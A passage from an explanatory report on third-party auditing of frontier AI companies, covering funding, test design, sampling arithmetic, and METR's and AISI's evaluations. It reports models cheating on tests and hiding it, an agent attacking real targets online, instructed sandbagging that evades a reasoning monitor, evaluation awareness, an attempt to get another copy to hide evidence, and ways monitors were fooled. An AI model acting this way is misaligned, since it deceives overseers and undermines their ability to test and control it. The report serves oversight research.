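The Accenture arrangement fails the condition about other business. In its favor, Accenture has a large business elsewhere, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a 20-person nonprofit could. The deal also isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will add other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers. But an evaluator with a joint sales business could lose that business as well as the evaluation fee, and direct payment by Anthropic rules out AAL-3 however much access Accenture gets.

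METR, by contrast, says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed having it take part in embedded evaluation at METR's own expense. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator that the company doesn't pay also depends on it for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes other ways companies keep influence, such as having a say over what some evaluators publish.

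### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose the most specific alternative. Each leading AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would use the fund to choose and pay auditors, and would move them to a different company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. The January estimate for an AAL-2 audit is about $1 million, so even the smallest contribution would pay for nine or ten.

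A smaller pool, the AI Safety Fund, already exists and has raised over $10 million since late 2023 from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It awards research grants, so it shows that competitors can share the cost of safety work, but not that they would let a fund choose their auditors. A levy on capital spending would also raise little from any company that has little capital spending because it rents its computing power. Basing the levy on the computing power each company uses might be fairer.

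AAL-3 requires payment from "a source other than auditees." Read literally, this excludes a pooled levy, because audited companies pay into it. But Brundage and colleagues list industry levies among the alternatives they would consider, so they probably mean that the company must not control the payment. A contract should make this explicit.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
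| The audited company | Money is available immediately | The auditor has a reason to please the client |
| A pooled levy on AI companies | Income grows with the industry, and no company picks its auditor | The companies may gain influence over the fund |
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor underestimates a risk they cover | They have little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
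| Government | It can require access as well as pay | Politicians may interfere, and rival states may not trust the result |
| Philanthropy | The auditor needs no fees from AI companies | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may have ties to the industry |

An insurer that has sold a company a policy has the most direct financial interest in an accurate audit, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI, such as a faulty product that costs a customer money. It suits the development of frontier models less well, because nobody has the record of past losses needed to set premiums. For catastrophic risks, a fund financed by a levy or by government looks more suitable, and companies could be required to admit whichever auditor the fund sends.

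Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, but they didn't recommend a particular model because so little evidence exists. Anthropic accepts that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but it is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work too urgent to wait.

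## Running a basic third-party test

Auditors do most of an AAL-1 audit through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a three-week test of whether a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

### From the claim to the report

The auditor starts by writing down the claim to be tested and the threat it concerns. "Cyberattacks" is too vague, because a system that adds nothing to a foreign intelligence service's skills may help a teenager a great deal. The auditor should therefore state the attacker's skill, tools, budget and number of attempts, and decide before testing what score would count as reliable help. Otherwise, an auditor who sees a score of 40% may be tempted to set the threshold above it.

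Next, the auditor needs access to several checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the model's chain of thought, and a version with the safety filters off, which all help in interpreting a low score. An earlier checkpoint may attempt tasks that the finished model has learned to refuse, and the chain of thought may show that the model misread the question or cheated. Testing with the filters off measures what the model can do, while testing with them on measures what a customer could get from it. Turning off the filters doesn't remove refusals the model learned in training, so the contract should also cover a version without those refusals, if the company has one.

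The auditor then runs tests that the model wasn't trained on. Max Fenkell of Scale AI explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those questions than on new ones of the same kind. To avoid this, Scale and the US government's AI testing center wrote 600 chemistry questions and kept the data private. An auditor who sends private questions through a company's API is also giving them to the company, so the contract should forbid the company from keeping them or training on them.

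After measuring what the model can do, the auditor tries to break its safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four government experts in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Automated attacks are useful because a person can try only a limited number of wordings in three weeks.

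These tests can do harm. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Before removing any filters, an auditor should isolate the test from the internet or arrange for someone to watch it live.

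For the rest of the test, the auditor examines the company. The auditor reads an overview of the safeguards, an organization chart, and the company's written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor also interviews key staff about who makes safety decisions and whom they report to. One useful question is who can delay a release, and whether that person reports to an executive whose bonus depends on releasing on time. The auditor can then compare the answers with the company's published policy.

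The company may correct factual errors in the draft report, but shouldn't be able to change its conclusions. A published statement might read:

> Over three weeks, we tested the 4 May version of the assistant through its API, with safety filters on and off. We found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. We did not test it with specialist hacking tools. We relied on the company's statement that this is the version it will release. This finding expires on 1 December, or earlier if the company changes the model, its tools or its filters.

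The dates and the omitted tools are invented. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions, and they also call for an automatic lapse. The fixed end date goes further, which is useful because the auditor may not hear about a change.

### What the auditor may conclude

"We found no evidence that the system can" is a much weaker statement than "the system can't." An AAL-1 audit should find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. Brundage and colleagues say that it can't detect:

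- abilities that appear only with sophisticated elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do;
- differences between the company's documents and what its staff actually do;
- systems or training runs that the company hasn't disclosed;
- any intentional concealment.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose an auditor makes 300 attempts to get forbidden help from a system, and the safeguards hold every time. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a result this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

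(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, so 300 clean trials give a bound of 1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials aren't enough to establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million clean trials. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

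The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If the 300 attempts are 30 rewordings of each of 10 ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the auditor has effectively run 10 trials. The upper bound is then about 26%.

It also assumes that later use will resemble the test. Someone looking for a weakness learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, rather than sending requests at random. Once they find a method that works, they can repeat it and post it online. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 would get through. A 300-trial test has a 74% chance of missing this weakness, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding it, even without learning from earlier attempts.

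The auditor should report how well safeguards hold up against an attacker with a stated number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a measure, which counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attacks. The result still depends on how good the attackers are, but it is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

### How a test goes wrong

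Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The auditor may have given it poor tools, too few attempts or too little computing power. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing. The auditor can check for this by raising the budget and running the test again. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the auditor should report it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

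Refusals can lower a score too. GPT-6 Astra got 55.78% on 322 virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, but 63.11% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Human experts averaged 22.1%, well below both scores, so the adjustment mattered less here than it would for a model near the threshold. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out abilities that neither it nor its outside testers saw.

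Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is harder to deal with. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organization was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows that an agent can learn a lot about its testers, but not that it will behave differently because of it. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, believes testers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models think nobody is watching.

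A chain of thought that mentions a test is one warning sign, but not finding such a mention isn't very reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment doesn't measure how often Astra would underperform unprompted, but it means that an AAL-1 auditor can't rule out deliberate underperformance by reading the model's reasoning.

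A better check is to give the model matched tasks, one that looks like a test and another that looks like ordinary work, and compare the results. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, goes further and tells Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, because ordinary use shows how the model behaves unobserved, while a designed test can cover a danger that hasn't come up yet. At AAL-2, auditors can also use their access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance.

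The company may also release something different from what the auditor tested, a form of configuration drift. An easy partial check at AAL-1 is to save a few hundred harmless prompts and the model's answers, resend the prompts through the public service after release, and look for large differences in the answers. Configuration mistakes happen even when the model has not changed. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original run.

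Lack of time makes all of this worse. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio ended up with four, after narrowing the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, the evaluators' common standard, describes 20 business days as often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A four-day test is too short for AAL-1, however good the testers are. Readers can usually tell that a test was rushed from its list of omissions, so they should be suspicious of a short report that doesn't have one.

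### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June (METR, 2026), is the best recent example of a competent test that failed to produce a usable number. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. On the technical side, this access is close to what AAL-1 requires.

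METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

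The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). According to Transformer, that is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. When METR counted the cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far longer than any task in the set. Discarding the attempts gave an estimate of about 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), but left no data for several informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

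None of the scoring rules is clearly right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting every theft as a failure may understate its ability. Finding the flaw may also take skill, and if the claim is about hacking, that is the skill the auditor wants to measure. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another auditor might have found less cheating. The problem extends beyond METR and OpenAI, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

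METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, that it could not fully automate AI research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR had to base these judgments on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. They may well be correct, but an outside test should catch a model that breaks with the trend, and judgments based on that trend and the company's own figures might not.

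METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehavior, and that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught the behavior and disclosed it, which suggests that it would also catch something worse. This inference is reasonable but limited, since catching clumsy misbehavior doesn't prove that OpenAI would catch misbehavior that was carefully hidden. METR similarly cautions that if future models misbehave much less, it may be because they have learned to avoid detection, and that a test before release can't determine whether this is the reason. Finding out would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which embedding evaluators inside the company is meant to provide.

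The terms of publication limited the evaluation too. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR takes no fee but gets free use of the models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. The developers took part in 12, and the other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

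### Government tests before release

A government institute has some advantages over a small nonprofit. It can pay for its own staff and computers, and some of its people can see classified information about threats. According to the UK government, AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how narrow a pre-release test can be. AISI examined how easy it would be to monitor the model by reading its reasoning. It studied samples of Astra's raw reasoning and checked what the ordinary user API provided. OpenAI says only that AISI had "a limited amount of testing time."

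AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These abilities could help a model evade a monitor. Separately, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from the API's output on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had intended to rely on such summaries for monitoring during its own cyber tests.

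AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, and it couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent. It therefore made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall. That restraint is a good example for an AAL-1 report. The work was narrower than an AAL-1 audit, because it covered one property of the model and not the company's decisions.

A later AISI result shows the value of a second opinion. OpenAI reported at release that Astra respected security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. Both findings could be true, since the tests used different settings. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have had a more favorable view of Astra, and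 AISI's finding came 25 days after the release.

The US equivalent is in worse shape. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear officials might soften its findings to suit the industry. Buyers and insurers can't rely on unpublished findings, though these may still help a government.

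An executive order of 2 June invites American developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. This is a more realistic period than SecureBio's four days, but the arrangement is voluntary, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials have declined to hand over key documents about it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, with a possible 30-day extension. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill would also let a company release its model if the government missed the deadline, so an understaffed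 agency could approve models by default.

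## Checking a company's own account over several months

If a company reports that a model scored 12% on its hacking test, an AAL-1 auditor can do little more than repeat the figure, while an AAL-2 auditor reruns the test. Brundage and colleagues still expect AAL-2 auditors to use the company's documents, which saves time, but the auditors must base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months. Much of their work is verifying most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

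### From the safety case to the evidence

The January paper lists the methods of an AAL-2 audit but doesn't put them in order. An auditor can begin by marking every factual claim in the safety case and asking what record should exist if the claim is true.

To check test scores, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal evaluations. The sample should come from the full list of runs in the testing logs, not from the company's report. If a company tried ten setups and published the lowest score, rerunning the published setup would give the same score and seem to confirm it, while the other nine runs would appear only in the logs.

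The auditor can sample the training logs and training data to check whether the model was trained on the test questions. The auditor also compares the logs with the company's records of how it allocated computing power.

The auditor then tests the system with every safeguard removed, not just the filters, and puts the safeguards back one at a time to measure how much each contributes. Safeguards that share a weakness add little protection when combined. For example, a company could truthfully claim that each of its three safeguards stops 90% of attacks, even if the same 10% get past all three.

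Interviews show how a company makes decisions in practice. The auditor should choose whom to interview, and include staff from safety, security, policy and product. It helps to ask people from each department separately to describe the same release, including who objected, on what evidence, and what happened next. If the release checklist records a safety review on Monday but the safety staff first saw the model on Wednesday, the auditor has found a gap between policy and practice.

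### Sampling the decision records

To check whether the company follows its release policy, the auditor traces decisions through checklists, records of concerns that staff raised with their managers, and minutes. A large company may have too many decisions to check them all. Suppose it has 200 decision records, four of which break policy, and the auditor reads 25 at random. The chance of missing all four is:

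(175/200) × (174/199) × (173/198) × (172/197) ≈ 0.58, or 58%

The first fraction is the chance that one of the four bad records is among the 175 the auditor doesn't read. The other fractions come from the same calculation for the remaining bad records. If the auditor samples 100 records, the chance of missing all four falls to 6%.

An auditor who knows where to look can read fewer records and still be more likely to find a bad decision. If all four bad decisions were among 40 that the company made in a hurry just before a launch, an auditor who checked a random 25 of those 40 would miss all four only 1.5% of the time. The auditor should still read some of the other records, in case the bad decisions are elsewhere.

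If the company has withheld the four records, the auditor could read all the remaining 196 and find nothing wrong. The auditor can partly address this by starting from something the company can't easily hide, such as a list of the models its customers have used, and asking for the decision record behind each one. A missing record then counts as a finding. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A company that forges a complete set of records could still pass an AAL-2 audit.

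### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

AAL-2 auditors also have to confirm that customers are getting the audited model. One method is to compare statistical signatures, which describe how often a model gives each possible answer to a fixed set of prompts. This refines the AAL-1 check of resending saved prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer means little, but the pattern over many answers is fairly stable. The auditor tests whether the answers from the audited model and the public service could plausibly have come from the same model.

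The number of answers an auditor needs depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the deployed model answers "yes" 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 350 answers from each model. If the deployed model answers "yes" 69% of the time, the auditor needs about 33,000 from each. Combining many prompts can reduce these numbers, because small differences add up.

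A signature is therefore best at catching large changes, such as a company quietly substituting a smaller model, and poor at catching narrow ones. A company could retrain a model to help with one kind of weapon while leaving its other answers almost unchanged. A model with a back door, which misbehaves only when it receives a secret phrase, would match the audited model on every prompt without that phrase.

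A mismatch in the answers doesn't prove that the company swapped the model. New filters, new standing instructions or a change in how the chips round numbers can all alter the answers. The auditor should ask the company to explain the difference and then check the explanation. The auditor should also use accounts that the company can't identify. Otherwise, the company could send the auditor's prompts to the audited model and everyone else's to a different one. Cryptographic proof of which model is running would be stronger evidence, but AAL-2 doesn't require it.

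### What the model's internals can reveal

The hardest AAL-2 task is to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators can't do this by sending prompts and reading answers. Until its release, a deceptive model that recognizes tests would give the same answers as a safe one.

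Apollo supports this with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that o3's belief about being tested affected its behavior. No one could have run the experiment with ordinary API access.

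Models may also recognize a test without writing that they have. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview's activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing an answer. It found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness. The 6.5% is an estimate, because researchers have to infer what a pattern of activations means.

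Apollo wants outside evaluators to get at least the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further), versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and the model's activations. If a company can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, evaluators should be able to do that too. More generally, evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers had, unless the company shows that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

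Apollo calls this white-box access, but a company could provide every item without handing over the model's weights. AAL-2 auditors also already see some internals. The equal-access rule is attractive because it adapts to new methods, but a company that did little internal testing would have to give outsiders little access.

Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so deeper access would benefit its own work. Its main point, that a model's internals can reveal things its outputs don't, is still convincing. It is less clear how much more outsiders would find with that access, because the Mythos results came from Anthropic's own staff, who know the model well.

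### Secrecy and security

A company that opens its records and models to outsiders risks leaks, theft and sabotage. An auditor who works for several competitors may carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law can restrict access to training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information. Brundage and colleagues take these concerns seriously, and their prediction of AAL-2's readiness is conditional on investment in protecting companies' intellectual property.

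The proposed methods are already used in other industries. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and different auditors could see different parts of the company. In mergers, "clean teams" examine confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could give someone an unfair advantage. For model tests, the company could provide an isolated environment that prevents the auditor from taking anything out and the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this kind of mutual protection, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

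These measures protect files better than they protect knowledge. An auditor who learns how a company trains its models will still know it after the audit, so companies also rely on nondisclosure agreements like the one that covered METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. For a pilot in 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, then answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

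METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible," but had two major disagreements about the evidence.

One of METR's major objections was that Opus 4.6 might have recognized Anthropic's artificial test scenarios. METR had also seen the model cheat on tasks, and suspected that Anthropic's tests had missed other misbehavior. It was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

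Anthropic's private answers gave METR two useful facts that a reader of the public report could not have known at the time. One of Anthropic's experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems, and Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks it was meant to cover.

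Anthropic redacted five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little harm. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training.

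METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, discussed the survey again. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five didn't choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. By the May review, it had learned that one never answered the question directly.

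Even 16 clear answers would have settled little, because the lowest option was "unlikely," meaning a chance below 50%. METR also objected that the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk. AI could also greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report hadn't shown this, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence.

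METR was reassured partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Auditors won't have this evidence before a release, and may never have it for a model that a company uses only internally.

### The frontier risk report of May 2026

METR went further in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received private information about incidents, monitoring and how the companies used AI agents.

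METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active company investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

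For one part of the work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, much as a company can read a model's chain of thought. METR inferred that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans.

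Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company and that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, so the public saw less than METR did. In a later study, based on deeper access to Anthropic, METR acknowledged that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions had been redacted, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

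The table compares this work with what AAL-2 requires.

| AAL-2 requirement | Reviews of Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several months of work | About three weeks and seven weeks | Exercise dated February to March |
| Reruns of the company's own tests | None described; METR drew on its own tests | METR ran its own tests on internal models |
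| Logs and decision records | Internal critiques, written answers and summaries | Private information on incidents, AI use and monitoring |
| Staff interviews across departments | Written exchanges with staff | One researcher worked inside Anthropic |

The reviews of Anthropic's reports fall short of AAL-2. METR tested the company's argument closely but took most of the underlying facts from Anthropic. For the survey, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. An AAL-2 auditor would have read the originals and interviewed the five employees. Anthropic could also veto publication of both reviews. METR disclosed this and wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information in future.

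The Frontier Risk Report comes much closer to AAL-2 on the technical side, and it covers internal models, which tests of public products miss. But METR was estimating one kind of risk at four companies, not checking whether each had followed its stated procedures. Its work shows that companies will grant much of the access an AAL-2 audit needs, but it doesn't show that anyone has completed one.

### Does the company follow its own safety framework?

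Most leading AI companies have a safety framework, a policy for what they will do if their models become more dangerous. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assessors checked whether companies complied with these policies. They point to a proposal by Aidan Homewood and colleagues for structured compliance reviews by third parties.

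Such a review can apply the AAL-2 methods to a narrower question. For each promise in the framework, the reviewer decides what evidence would show that the company kept it. If the company promises to finish certain tests before a release, the reviewer compares the date on the results with the date customers first got the model. If the company promises only to take "appropriate" precautions, the reviewer should report that the promise is too vague to check.

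A company can also stay in compliance by changing its commitments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that helps people create novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may give such actors significant help, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reviewer who read only the current policy would miss it. Compliance reviews should compare successive versions and report where the company has loosened its commitments.

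Someone also has to commission the review. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hasn't done so.

### What an internal audit department can do

Internal auditors usually work for the company but report to its board, which gives them some independence from the managers they check. They can keep working between outside audits, check whether managers fixed earlier problems, and see material that the company won't share with outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal audit department could do this job.

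They recommend checking the models, the systems around them, and the people who make decisions, because a company can have good policies and still have bad practices. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched.

The three areas also need different schedules. An annual audit may be enough for the board's oversight, which changes slowly, but it is too infrequent for models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. They suggest checking the highest-risk areas more often and conducting rapid reviews after incidents. These reviews take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.

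Gomez and colleagues favor having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. The internal auditors could keep the most sensitive evidence to themselves, while the specialists relied on answers those auditors had validated. This protects secrets but would weaken an AAL-2 audit, because the specialists would again be trusting the company's employees. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's 2025 pilot as an example, since METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the most sensitive evidence.

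An outside auditor can still save time by starting from the internal auditors' files. Repeating a random sample of their checks would show how far to trust the rest, and their list of unresolved problems is a good guide to which records to read first.

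## Overseeing a company continuously from inside

An AAL-2 audit covers several months, and the company can change its models the day after the auditor leaves. An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and follows changes as they happen. The auditor also no longer assumes the company is acting in good faith, so company records are of little use unless there is a way to verify that they weren't forged. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 infeasible in January 2026. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, on terms that go part of the way toward AAL-3.

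### The AAL-3 checklist

An AAL-3 audit needs all of the following:

- The engagement lasts several years, long enough to follow more than one generation of models.
- The auditor has white-box access to every model, including unfinished models and those the company uses only internally.
- The auditor can examine any system, process or decision.
- The auditor monitors training and deployment live, instead of waiting for the company to hand over logs.
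- Compute accounting shows where the company's computing power went, so that a hidden training run would leave a gap.
- The auditor's pay comes from a source the company doesn't control.
- Certificates lapse when something material changes.

Several of these are of little use alone. An auditor who has the weights of every listed model but no compute accounting can't tell whether the list is complete. Even with both, an auditor whose income depends on the company may hesitate to report what they find.

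A contract can easily weaken an auditor's right to examine any decision. If it promises "all relevant information," the company gets to judge what is relevant. A better contract would list the exceptions and name an outsider to settle disputes about them. The auditor should also be free to publish every refusal.

### How a certificate lapses

For a finding to lapse automatically when one of its stated conditions fails, the auditor needs a way to detect the change and a rule for what happens next.

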